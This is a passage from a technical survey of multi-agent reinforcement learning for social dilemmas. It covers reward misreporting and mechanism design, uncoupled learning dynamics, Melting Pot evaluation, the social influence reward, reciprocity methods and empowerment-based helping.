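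The most effective lie depends on the social preference of the agent that receives it. The table applies three preferences to the two options above. The inequity-averse agent has the weights from the earlier example, α = 1 for being behind and β = 0.5 for being ahead.

| The agent's preference | True report: 0 or 1 | Multiplied by 10: 0 or 10 | Multiplied by 10, then reduced by 10: −10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
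| Sum of rewards | 3 against 2, takes the first | 3 against 11, takes the second | −7 against 1, takes the second |
| Inequity aversion | 1.5 against 1, takes the first | 1.5 against −8, takes the first | −3.5 against 0.5, takes the second |
| Sum, with each agent's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 against 1, a tie | 1 against 1, a tie | 1 against 1, a tie |

Exaggeration alone backfires against the inequity-averse agent, because the second option then seems to put the other agent nine points ahead. For exaggeration to work, the other agent also has to claim that it is badly off.

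Rescaling cancels any such a and b, so neither lie has an effect. Demir and colleagues rescale rewards in a similar way, though for a different purpose. However, rescaling counts the difference between an agent's worst and best outcomes equally for every agent by assumption, even if one agent has much more at stake. Agents can also still lie in other ways. Demir and colleagues take the range from an agent's past rewards, so a single invented reward of 1,000 would make that agent look badly off from then on.

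Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules under which people do best by reporting the truth. The best-known solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each participant for the loss its report causes the others. In the example, the exaggerated report reduces the first agent's reward by 2, so the other agent would pay 2 to gain 1 and would do better to report honestly. If the second option were really worth 5 to the other agent, it could report 5, pay 2 and still gain 3 overall, and the sum of rewards would also rise.

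But this solution needs someone to collect payments in something that all the participants value in known units, usually money. It therefore assumes the common scale that rewards lack. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that without payments, if there are at least three possible outcomes and participants may rank them in any way, a deterministic rule can ensure that no one ever gains by lying only if it lets one participant decide everything.

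Reputation is another possible remedy. Jaques and colleagues trained agents to send one another messages, and argue that a speaker gains nothing from unreliable messages when the same agents meet repeatedly, because listeners would stop responding to them. They add that this may not hold in one-off encounters. The argument works for a false message about apples, which a listener can eventually compare with the map, but not for an inflated unit, because nothing the listener sees will ever contradict it.

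The experiments with social preferences described above don't test any of this, because the environment supplies every reward and no agent can choose what to report.

### What learners lose when payoffs stay private

If agents can't get reliable information about one another's rewards, they could learn without it. Game theorists have worked out part of what agents lose by doing so, in terms of Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

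Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning, an early multi-agent learning method, uses the other agents' rewards to look for a Nash equilibrium. Each agent observes the rewards that all agents receive and uses them to estimate the long-run value of each joint action for every agent. In each state, it computes an equilibrium of these estimates and acts on it. Without the others' rewards, an agent could estimate only its own values.

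Hart and Mas-Colell proved that some information of this kind is essential for a general guarantee. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who adjust their strategies continuously. Let x be everyone's current strategies and uⁱ player i's payoff function, the counterpart of a reward function. They call the adjustment uncoupled if it has the form

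dxⁱ/dt = Fⁱ(x; uⁱ)

In an uncoupled dynamic, each player can respond to what the others do and to its own payoff function, but not to the others' payoff functions. The theorem is that no uncoupled dynamic is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one. It assumes that the dynamic is smooth and that convergence includes linear stability, meaning that small deviations die out exponentially. It does not assume that players are rational or try to increase their payoffs. If players knew all the payoff functions, convergence would be easy in games with a single equilibrium, because each player could calculate it and move towards it.

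One of the two proofs uses a three-player game by James Jordan. Each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action with probability 1/2.

Suppose some uncoupled dynamic always converged. Let player 1 choose its first action with a probability slightly different from 1/2, while the others stay at 1/2. A small change to player 3's payoffs would make these probabilities the equilibrium, because player 1's equilibrium probability is whatever makes player 3 indifferent between its own actions. Player 1 would then have to keep its probability unchanged in the altered game. Its own payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell them apart and must do the same in the original game. The same reasoning applies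 to the other two players, so no player directly corrects its own deviation from 1/2.

This rules out stability. Close to the equilibrium, a matrix of partial derivatives describes how each player's adjustment responds to each player's deviation. The diagonal entries, which describe responses to one's own deviation, are all zero. The matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so they also sum to zero. But small deviations die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which would make the sum negative.

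The theorem does not rule out uncoupled dynamics that converge in some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, in which a player that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Nor does it rule out uncoupled dynamics that stay close to equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

Randomness and a little memory also help. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that needs only the last two rounds. If no player changed action between those rounds and a player's own action was its best reply to the others, that player repeats it. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Play eventually settles on an equilibrium in every game that has one without randomised strategies.

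This blind search can take a very long time. With five players, three actions each and one equilibrium, the players have to hit the right combination by chance twice in a row. Each hit has a 1 in 243 chance, so the search takes roughly 60,000 rounds. Cleanup has far too many strategies for such a search, because each strategy must cover a thousand steps.

Another option is to aim for a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. If a mediator drew a combination from it and privately told each player its part, as a traffic light tells drivers when to go, no player would gain by disobeying. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell published a simple procedure, now known as regret matching, that reaches such equilibria without a mediator. After each round, a player looks at all the past rounds in which it took its latest action and calculates how much more it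 would have earned on average with each alternative. It switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to this regret, and otherwise repeats its action. It needs only its own payoff function and a record of what everyone did. If all the players follow the procedure, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

These results have limited relevance to cooperation, because in a social dilemma the equilibrium may be the outcome to avoid. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever the other player does, so two players who know nothing about each other's payoffs can easily converge to mutual defection. This is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium, yet both players would do better by cooperating.

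Unlike Nash Q-learning, social preferences use the other agents' rewards to change each agent's payoff function, and each agent then learns independently in the resulting game. This learning is uncoupled with respect to the new payoff functions, so reward access alone does not avoid the problem that Hart and Mas-Colell identified. Reward access helps if the new game belongs to one of the favourable families. Two agents that both maximise the sum of their rewards meet this condition because their payoffs are identical, but inequity-averse agents generally have different payoffs, so their game is not guaranteed to belong to such a family.

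### Situations in which access is realistic

Most of the objections disappear if one developer owns all the agents, as the operator of a fleet of warehouse robots might. The developer can read every reward, has no reason to falsify any of them, and chooses the units they are measured in. It can also replace the individual rewards with a shared one. *CoDreamer* (2024), a method in which agents communicate and learn predictive models of their environment, does this in its experiments on Melting Pot games. It rewards every agent with the sum of all the agents' individual rewards, and evaluates the agents only with the partners they trained with.

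A developer may also need access to other agents' rewards only during training, in a simulator. The deployed agent then doesn't need to know the rewards of unfamiliar agents it meets, but the developer still has to include plausible versions of those agents in the simulator and decide what they value.

An agent can reconstruct other agents' rewards if those rewards depend on events it can see. This works for rewards from collecting apples, and it may work for some real outcomes, such as whether a delivery arrived. It fails when the same event is worth different amounts to different agents, or when part of the reward depends on something internal, such as battery wear.

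Owners could also agree to disclose information about their agents' rewards. Car manufacturers, for example, might agree that their cars will report delays in seconds, a common unit that others could partly check against the cars' positions. But each car's actual reward might also depend on energy use or comfort. Having agents account for others' delays is less ambitious than having them account for others' rewards, but it is much easier to verify.

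None of these replies covers an agent that keeps learning after deployment among unfamiliar agents with other owners. The agent is still training, so no earlier training phase could provide all the information. It can see events but doesn't know what they are worth to the others, and it may meet agents whose owners have signed no agreement. A manufacturer could still share rewards within its own fleet, but its cars would have to treat everyone else differently.

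The same situation is a problem for many methods that claim to avoid reward access. Jaques and colleagues call centralised training less realistic than training each agent independently, but their independently trained agents still receive every other agent's latest action. Mohamed and colleagues justify sharing all agents' observations and actions during training on the grounds that centralised training methods already do so. That makes the comparison with those methods fair, but it doesn't make the assumption realistic, because a manufacturer that won't report its cars' rewards probably won't share their camera recordings either.

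The shared observations add little when every agent sees the whole map, as in Mohamed and colleagues' main experiments, but much more when views are limited. Mohamed and colleagues also keep agents with the same partners throughout training and measure performance in its final part, so their results do not cover learning among strangers either.

### What Melting Pot allows

Mohamed and colleagues also object that the success of a method that reads rewards doesn't show whether agents could learn to cooperate without reading them. This is correct, and it matters if the aim is to explain how cooperation arises among independent learners. A developer with a simulator may care more about whether policies learned with reward access still work without it among unfamiliar agents, which Melting Pot can test.

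Leibo and colleagues divide each test into a physical environment and a background population of unfamiliar agents. Developers may train their agents in the environment as much as they like, but not with the background population. During training they may give agents "privileged access to the rewards and observations of co-players". This information is unavailable in the test scenarios, so a policy that relies on it will do badly. In a later version, Agapiou and colleagues sum up the training rules as "anything goes", provided that nobody trains on the test scenarios. One of the three algorithms they tested uses this freedom by giving its critic the other players' observations.

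Melting Pot allows access to other agents' rewards during training but not during execution. It also forbids learning during a test, so a good score can show that a policy performs well with unfamiliar agents, but not how agents would perform if they kept learning among them.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest with the same rules. The tested agents received only images and their own rewards, while the designers of the background agents could use privileged information about events in the game to train particular behaviours. One background agent, for example, cleans the river in Cleanup only when others are cleaning. Contestants could study the background agents, including their code, in 22 public scenarios, but the final ranking used 51 hidden scenarios. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the best earlier baseline, and their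 solutions ranged from learned policies to hand-written rules.

Leibo and colleagues used their tests to compare selfish agents with prosocial ones, which shared rewards during training to maximise the group's average. The prosocial agents did worse overall. One reason is that an agent can't easily tell how much of a shared reward it caused, so some agents learn to do little. In Cleanup, however, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that acted at random.

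In two coordination games, one of them a stag hunt, strangers also caused a problem for prosocial agents, which had been trained with reward access. With two of the three algorithms, these agents scored about as well as selfish ones in training but closer to random play in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so strangers who defected could exploit them.

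Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger set of games, and the prosocial agents again did worse overall but better in Cleanup. This time the prosocial agents also did best in the stag hunt, as well as in a prisoner's dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest. The reversal is hard to interpret because the algorithms and the scenarios had both changed since the first study, and because Agapiou and colleagues did only three training runs per game and did not tune each method carefully.

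These scores count only the rewards of the tested agents. Leibo and colleagues also measured the strangers' rewards, which were higher on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The prosocial agents never had access to the strangers' rewards, but they had learned to benefit their training partners, and much of that behaviour also benefited strangers. The exceptions were mainly games that require close collaboration, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners.

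## Rewarding an agent for influencing what others do

An agent that can't observe other agents' rewards may still be able to tell how those agents react to it. Jaques and colleagues give an agent extra reward for actions that change what other agents do, whether or not the others benefit. The researchers expect agents to coordinate better when their actions depend on one another, and hope the agents will also cooperate in social dilemmas as a result.

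### The influence reward

Agent k's reward at each step becomes

rᵏ = αeᵏ + βcᵏ

where eᵏ is the ordinary reward from the environment, cᵏ is the social influence reward, and α and β are weights. The influence reward compares two probability distributions over the action of another agent j. One is j's distribution given the action that k actually took, p(aʲ | aᵏ). The other, p(aʲ), averages j's distributions over all the actions that k might have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, added up over all the other agents:

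cᵏ = Σⱼ Σₐⱼ p(aʲ | aᵏ) · ln [p(aʲ | aᵏ) / p(aʲ)]

The inner sum runs over j's possible actions. The divergence is zero if k's action made no difference to j, and it grows as the two distributions become more different.

Suppose j goes left with probability 0.9 after k's action A and with probability 0.1 after action B, and k chooses each half the time. On average j then goes left with probability 0.5. If k takes action A, it earns

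0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. Action B earns the same by symmetry.

If k chose A nine times out of ten, j would go left with probability 0.82 on average. k would receive a reward of only 0.025 for A, because j's response to A is close to its average behavior, and 1.24 for the rare action B. Averaged over k's choices, the reward would fall from 0.37 to 0.15. An agent that becomes predictable therefore loses much of its influence reward, even if the other agent responds to each action as before.

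This average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much an observer can learn about one action from seeing the other. Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward equals this mutual information in expectation. They reward each action separately so that k can learn which of its actions had an effect.

Two agents can act alike without influencing each other, for example when both walk towards the same ripe apples. To exclude such cases, Jaques and colleagues change only agent k's action and hold fixed everything else that agent j's action depends on, which is j's observation and the memory in its network. This requires knowing what j would have done if k had acted differently.

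### From shared policies to a learned model

The basic version gets this information directly from j's policy network. Agent k feeds the network the actions it might have taken and reads off j's action probabilities. This requires j's policy to take k's action as an input and k to choose its action first. Jaques and colleagues therefore divide the group into influencers, which act first, and agents that can only be influenced. Every agent's policy receives other agents' actions even when those agents are out of view.

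In Cleanup, the best setting had one influencer. In a high-scoring run, this agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so agents that couldn't see the apple field could tell from its movements whether there were apples. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance bees use to indicate where food is. Such a signal could make cleaning easier to learn, because it shows the agent at the river that its work has produced apples. But this is one example from a successful run, and the best setting also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced. They therefore had a reason to respond to the influencer even when its movements carried no useful information.

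In the next version, agents send messages. At each step, every agent picks one of a few symbols, which the others receive at the following step. The influence reward trains only the part of the network that picks symbols, while the part that picks actions learns from the environment's reward alone. A message affects actions one step later, so no agent has to move first and the agents no longer have to be divided into two groups. Every agent can influence all the others, but calculating the influence reward still requires the other agents' policy networks.

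Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages can't be harmful in the way that influence through actions can. A listener can ignore a message, and it learns to respond only if doing so increases its own reward. In Cleanup, they got the best results when the part of the agent that chooses messages received only the influence reward and no reward from the environment.

They support the argument by showing that, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also earned more individual reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the idea that the messages were useful, but good training could produce the same correlation, because an agent that has failed to learn earns little and may also respond to nothing. Even a message that helps its listener may not help the group, since telling an agent where to find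 apples in Harvest can speed up the destruction of a patch.

Influence was also rare, exceeding an agent's own average in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as listeners responding only when a message is useful to them. In these steps, the messages were closely related to the listeners' next actions, whereas agents trained without the influence reward showed almost no such relationship. Part of this difference arises because they selected steps with high influence and then measured the mutual information between messages and actions, which is nearly the same quantity. This selection doesn't affect their finding that agents trained with the influence reward more consistently matched a particular symbol to a particular action of their own.

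In the last version, agents have no access to other agents' policy networks. Each agent instead has a model of other agents, an additional part of its network that learns to predict what all the others will do next. The model's inputs are everyone's previous actions and the agent's own view of the map. The agent calculates its influence by replacing its own action with alternatives and comparing the predictions. The agents can therefore learn without a central trainer.

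Jaques and colleagues point out that a model trained on past behaviour can distinguish influence from coincidence if it takes k's observations and memory fully into account. Because k's action depends only on what k has observed and on chance, any remaining link between k's action and j's next one must come from the action itself. A real model accounts for k's observations and memory only approximately, and it has few examples of actions that k rarely takes. To limit the errors, Jaques and colleagues reward only influence on agents that k can see.

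### How well the agents did

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with five random seeds for each setting. In three experiments, they compared agents rewarded for influence with ordinary actor-critic agents and with agents that had the same network and inputs but no influence reward. The influence agents collected more reward than both in every experiment, so the improvement did not come only from the additional inputs or from learning to predict others. In the message experiment, their lead was significant for most of training.

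The paper's larger claim is that influence agents exceed the earlier scores of inequity-averse agents, 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, without access to anyone's rewards. The final scores in the supplement give a more mixed picture:

| Agents | Information about other agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic | None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, as Hughes and colleagues reported it | Received rewards | 275 | 750 |
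| Influence, basic version | Policy networks and actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | Policy networks and messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model | Actions | 392 | 588 |

No version of the influence reward beats inequity aversion in both games. The learned model does so only in Cleanup, and the two versions that do so in Harvest need other agents' policy networks. Jaques and colleagues write that they rely "only on agents viewing each other's actions", but this describes the learned model, which scored 162 points less than inequity aversion in Harvest. The table therefore shows only that, in each game, some version beat inequity aversion without using other agents' rewards, and in Harvest those versions used policy networks, which are just as private.

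The comparison with inequity aversion is also between two papers. Jaques and colleagues compared Hughes and colleagues' published scores with the best result of their own random search, which they ran separately for each game and version. The winning settings differ greatly. The basic version, for instance, uses one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest, with a different measure of divergence in each game. Picking the best of many settings based on five seeds also favours settings that got lucky seeds. To check for this, Jaques and colleagues plotted the five best settings for each type of agent together. The influence agents stayed ahead, but the check covered only the paper's own baselines, not inequity aversion.

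In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues followed Hughes and colleagues in excluding runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs can have a very high collective return because the other agents find it easier to harvest sustainably when one fewer agent is eating apples. When Jaques and colleagues multiplied the collective return by a measure of equality, the influence agents still scored higher.

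They did train one kind of agent with reward access themselves. These agents maximised their own reward plus 0.85 times the sum of everyone else's, and achieved high collective returns in both games, though with very unequal shares. In Cleanup, every setting that produced a collective return above 20 left at least one agent with zero or less. Comparing these agents with the influence agents would be the fairest available comparison between influence and reward access, since both used the same software and the same search for settings, but the supplement's table of final scores omits the agents with reward access.

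### Influence without benefit

The influence reward does not depend on what happens to the other agent. In the earlier example, k earns 0.37 nats whether going left leads j to an apple or into a fining beam. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which proposes a different reward based on agents' control over their own futures, also criticizes the influence reward for applying whether or not the influence benefits the agent or its targets. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the result may depend on the task and on how designers balance the influence reward against ordinary reward.

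Their simplest test shows why the influence reward can still appear to make agents helpful. One agent is trapped in a box, and another can either let it out or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. After training, agents without the influence reward never opened the box. Agents with it opened the box in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and the influence reward rose sharply when they did. But this environment has no harmful action that would influence the other agent to a similar degree. If the agent could also lock others up, that would change their behaviour too, and the influence reward would give it no reason to prefer letting them out.

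Taking something from another agent can also count as influence. In Coins, an agent that takes a coin of the other agent's colour gains one point, and the other agent loses two. Taking the coin also makes the other agent turn towards the next coin, so the first agent may earn an influence reward as well.

Punishment could work the same way. If other agents in Harvest have learned to avoid an agent because of its fining beam, that agent strongly affects where they go. Fines can improve cooperation there, as they did with inequity-averse agents, but the influence reward doesn't distinguish fining a greedy agent from fining one that is holding back.

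The learned model also gives an agent an incentive to stay where it can see others, because it earns influence reward only for agents in its view. Jaques and colleagues mention that this could encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also seek company. They also describe earlier game characters that were designed to maximise their effect on a player's future state and tended to stay near the player.

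This incentive can be strong. In the learned model's best Harvest setting, the weight β was about 2.5 once fully phased in. At that weight, the 0.37 nats in the example would add about 0.93 to an agent's reward, nearly as much as an apple, and the agent could earn this at every step from each agent in view. But agents in Harvest benefit from spreading out, and McKee and colleagues found that their more altruistic agents kept further away from others. This conflict might be one reason the learned model scored so much lower in Harvest than the basic version, which also rewards influence on agents out of view. Jaques and colleagues didn't test this, and a less accurate estimate of influence could explain the gap equally well.

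### Later tests

Other researchers have had less success with the influence reward. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, compared several kinds of agents in Cleanup and Harvest, again in groups of five. They tuned every method, and when testing influence, they rewarded all agents for influencing others in view. In Cleanup, influence did only slightly better than independent learning and about as well as curiosity, a reward for observations that the agent failed to predict. Agents with a social value orientation, which read the others' rewards, did clearly better, especially when their target angles varied. In Harvest, these methods differed little.

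The tie with the curiosity reward suggests that the small improvement may have had nothing to do with other agents. Both rewards discourage an agent from settling into a routine too early, and in Cleanup an agent that tries more things is more likely to discover cleaning. The study can't confirm this explanation, and it was too short to show much about the influence reward's long-run effects. Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, whereas just phasing in the influence reward took between 20 and 350 million steps in Jaques and colleagues' first experiment.

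*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) also emphasises how many samples this approach needs. It accepts that influence can produce cooperation but, citing Jaques and colleagues, says this typically takes 100 million samples. In its own method, agents reward and punish one another, and those that behave alike learn to give similar incentives. This method needed about 5 million samples.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) used the influence reward as a baseline for a method in which agents give away part of their rewards. Over five seeds, the influence reward hardly improved the collective return in Coins or Cleanup. This version of Cleanup was smaller, with four agents on an 8 × 8 map, but harder in one respect, because agents had to walk to the waste instead of clearing it from a distance. The gifting agents did much better than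 the influence agents in both games. They also did better than inequity-averse agents that could read everyone's rewards.

*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment, a family of rewards that Jaques and colleagues say includes social influence. It found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the results in Cleanup or Harvest. The agents used a newer learning algorithm, PPO, which failed in Harvest with or without these rewards. But the settings were not tuned, and Jaques and colleagues' method depended heavily on tuning.

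None of these studies repeats the original experiment. They change the game, the learning algorithm or the amount of training, so they don't show that the published scores were wrong, but they show that the benefit is easily lost when these conditions change. Without a long search for settings and a very long training run, a developer who adds an influence reward to a new learner has little reason to expect the improvements that Jaques and colleagues reported.

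Mohamed and colleagues, whose newer method also works without access to other agents' rewards, discuss influence as related work but do not include an influence-based agent in their main experiments. Their main objection is that this approach treats influence itself as the social signal and does not represent how the other agent is doing. It is unclear which method performs better under the same conditions.

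### Making influence useful

Several recent methods still use influence, but for a more specific purpose. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues' *PIMAEX* (2025) combines influence with curiosity to help groups of agents explore. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has agents concentrate their influence on the same key parts of the environment's state, so that their coordination lasts longer.

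*MAGIC* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of harmful influence. It measures how an agent's action affects its teammates' states several steps later, whereas Jaques and colleagues measure the effect on another agent's action at the same or the next step. The method takes the full state and everyone's actions, replaces one agent's action with an alternative, and uses a learned model of the environment to predict the outcome of each action. The size of the influence is the difference between the teammates' predicted states.

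The method then filters this score by the team's advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. An action that greatly affects teammates but doesn't help the team should therefore receive little reward. *MAGIC* relies on centralised training, so it lacks the independence that the learned model of other agents was meant to provide.

The filter also requires a team result that every agent wants to improve. A social dilemma has no such result unless someone adds up the agents' individual rewards. If agent k instead filtered influence by its own advantage, it would earn extra reward for manipulating others to its own benefit. Filtering by agent j's advantage would reward influence that helps j, but k would then need j's rewards, j's critic, or an estimate of either.

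Jaques and colleagues make a similar suggestion for future work, that an agent could develop "a form of 'empathy'" by simulating how its actions affect another agent's value function instead of that agent's next action. A reward based on this effect would distinguish helping the other agent from harming it, but the agent would need to know or infer what the other agent values.

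## Reciprocating, preserving others' options and anticipating their learning

An agent that doesn't know what another agent values can still respond in kind to how the other treats it. It can also keep the other's options open or consider how the other will learn from their interactions. Researchers have developed learning methods based on each of these ideas, though some still use the other agent's rewards during training.

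### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so a partner that defects gains once and then faces retaliation. To use it, an agent has to see the partner's move and know whether it was cooperative. Both are hard in a Markov game, where cooperating can take hundreds of steps, many of them out of the agent's view.

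Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, get around this by ignoring the partner's actions. Their agent has a cooperative policy and a selfish one, and chooses between them by comparing its own average reward so far with a threshold:

T = (1 − α) · R(C, C) + α · R(C, D)

R(C, C) is the agent's average reward per step when both agents cooperate, R(C, D) is its average when it cooperates and the partner defects, and α sets how lenient the agent is. If the two averages are 1 and 0.2 and α is 0.25, the threshold is 0.8. The agent cooperates while its average is above 0.8 and acts selfishly otherwise. A partner that has defected can restore cooperation sooner by leaving the agent extra reward.

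Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both agents eventually get the same average reward as under mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold T, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that long-run averages don't depend on where the game starts. Harvest violates this assumption because a stripped patch never recovers.

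In the game Fishery, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1, or 3 once it has swum to the other side, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner. The conditional agents kept cooperating with partners that cooperated, but soon stopped when a partner took every fish.

The conditional agent does less well when losses are rare but large, as Peysakhovich and Lerer showed with two versions of Pong. In the first, a player that scores gains 1 and the other loses 2, so the best joint outcome is that nobody scores. Against a defector, an unconditional cooperator earned 18.4 points less than another defector would have, while the conditional agent earned only 4.6 less. Its partners earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting. The second version replaced the certain loss of 2 with a 10% chance of losing 20. The expected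 loss was the same, but in games of 1,000 steps the agent often noticed the defection too late. It earned 12.2 less than a defector would have, and its partners gained 5.7 by defecting. A strategy that judges each action by its expected consequences needs more computation, but it still made cooperation worthwhile for the partner.

The conditional agent needs no information about its partner while it acts, which is less than any method described so far except those that need others' information only for learning. But it does need both agents' rewards during training, because Peysakhovich and Lerer obtain the cooperative policy by letting two agents play each other, each maximising the sum of both agents' rewards. The method therefore works only if the real partner values roughly what the simulated one did, since leaving young fish to mature, for example, doesn't help a partner that has no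 use for mature fish.

### Matching a partner's niceness

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, do without the partner's reward in training as well. They train two types of agent together. Innovators maximise only their own reward. Imitators also receive a penalty equal to the squared difference between their own "niceness" and the innovator's. The niceness of one action by the innovator is

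n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s and a are the innovator's state and action. V(s) predicts the imitator's future reward from the innovator's state alone, and Q(s, a) also takes the action into account. If the innovator cleans the river and the prediction rises from 10 to 10.5, the action has a niceness of 0.5. The imitator adds up these values over the episode and gives older actions less weight, so it retaliates but also forgives.

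The imitator learns both functions from the innovator's states and actions and its own reward. It then measures its own niceness by feeding its own states and actions into the same network. This removes the need for the innovator's rewards, but in effect it assumes that the imitator affects the innovator exactly as the innovator would affect the imitator. Both agents must therefore have the same abilities, observations and payoffs. In Coins, each player has its own colour, so Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's observations.

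The network is also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes. Eccles and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the imitator's policy close to the innovator's. In Cleanup, agents trained with this term alone did no better than selfish learners, but without it the results varied more between runs.

Groups of one innovator and four imitators earned much more than selfish groups in Cleanup. In a typical episode, the innovator periodically set off to clean the river and several imitators joined it. The groups also earned more in Harvest, where they spread their eating over more of the episode. In Coins, the network correctly assigned a negative value (−0.35 on average) to taking the other player's coin and values near zero to everything else. The pairs still cooperated less reliably than an earlier version of tit-for-tat, which switches between a fully cooperative and a fully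 selfish policy but needs both agents' rewards to train those policies.

An imitator is penalized equally for being nicer or less nice than the innovator, so the penalty gives it no reason to cooperate first. Imitators make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish innovator, which has to discover this by trial and error. When Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean and let several copies of it keep learning without imitators, cleaning quickly declined.

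In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) have agents fine defectors instead of imitating them. Each agent trains a network to predict which action by another agent would most reduce its own reward. It treats an action as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. Worse defections bring larger fines, and the agent fines less often when earlier fines haven't worked. In Coins, pairs of these agents reached a collective reward of 24.6, compared with 0.01 when the network was untrained. The agents never read one another's rewards, but Tang and colleagues had to know each game's payoffs to choose a fine that would cancel what a defector could gain.

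Both methods judge an action by its effect on a single agent. Another agent that takes an apple the first one wanted therefore looks like a defector, even if it has just cleaned the river for everybody.

### Keeping another agent's options open

A helper can also ignore how others treat it and simply try to give them more options. The usual measure is empowerment, which is the influence an agent could have over its own future:

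E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions from state s, S′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between them. The influence reward equals, on average, the mutual information between two agents' actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n actions, so it is 0 for one state and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats for four. More options make many goals easier to achieve, so a helper that raises another agent's empowerment may be useful without knowing that agent's goal.

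Calculating empowerment requires a model of what would happen if the other agent took actions it may never take. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) instead estimates the agent's options from observed transitions. One measure is the number of states that the other agent, called the leader, can reach in n steps when it behaves as usual. Another is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also reflects how likely each state is. The helper has to exclude the variety added by its own movements, since otherwise it could raise the score by moving around. The simplest measure covers only one step, and it equals the entropy of the leader's next action if different actions always lead to different states.

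In the experiments, the leader could not succeed without the helper. In one grid, only the helper could hold open the door between the leader and an apple. Helpers that maximised the leader's options performed about as well as helpers trained on the leader's actual reward, and sometimes better.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) applies the idea to simulated people and more complex environments. It defines effective empowerment as

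E[I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …]

where Iₜ is the mutual information between the person's action at step t and a state some way into the future. The calculation uses the person's actual behaviour, not the best behaviour they could choose. The assistant learns representations of which states tend to follow which actions, so it doesn't have to simulate the alternatives. It did better than an earlier empowerment method in harder versions of a grid world with obstacles, and the approach also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The assistant needs the person's actions and the full state of the environment, but not their rewards.

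The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, greater effective empowerment guarantees people a higher minimum average reward. The proof assumes that people tend to choose better actions, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their goals are spread evenly over all the states. The average is taken over all goals, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular goal.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calculates empowerment from a known model of the system. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own. When both agents maximised their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to stand upright and hold the other down. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead, the left pendulum stood upright even when it had previously been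 too weak to do so.

A second experiment shows that helping one agent can reduce the others' options. In a flock of 100, every agent except the leader maximised the leader's empowerment. The leader ended up flying against the flock, while the rest aligned with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction. Agents in a social dilemma often want the same resources, so a designer first has to decide whose options to preserve.

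### When more options are the wrong help

Suppose a leader wants to stay in a warm room. Opening the door would let it reach three more rooms but also let the heat out. If each room counts as one state, opening the door raises the leader's empowerment from 0 to 1.39 nats, so the helper opens it and makes the leader worse off.

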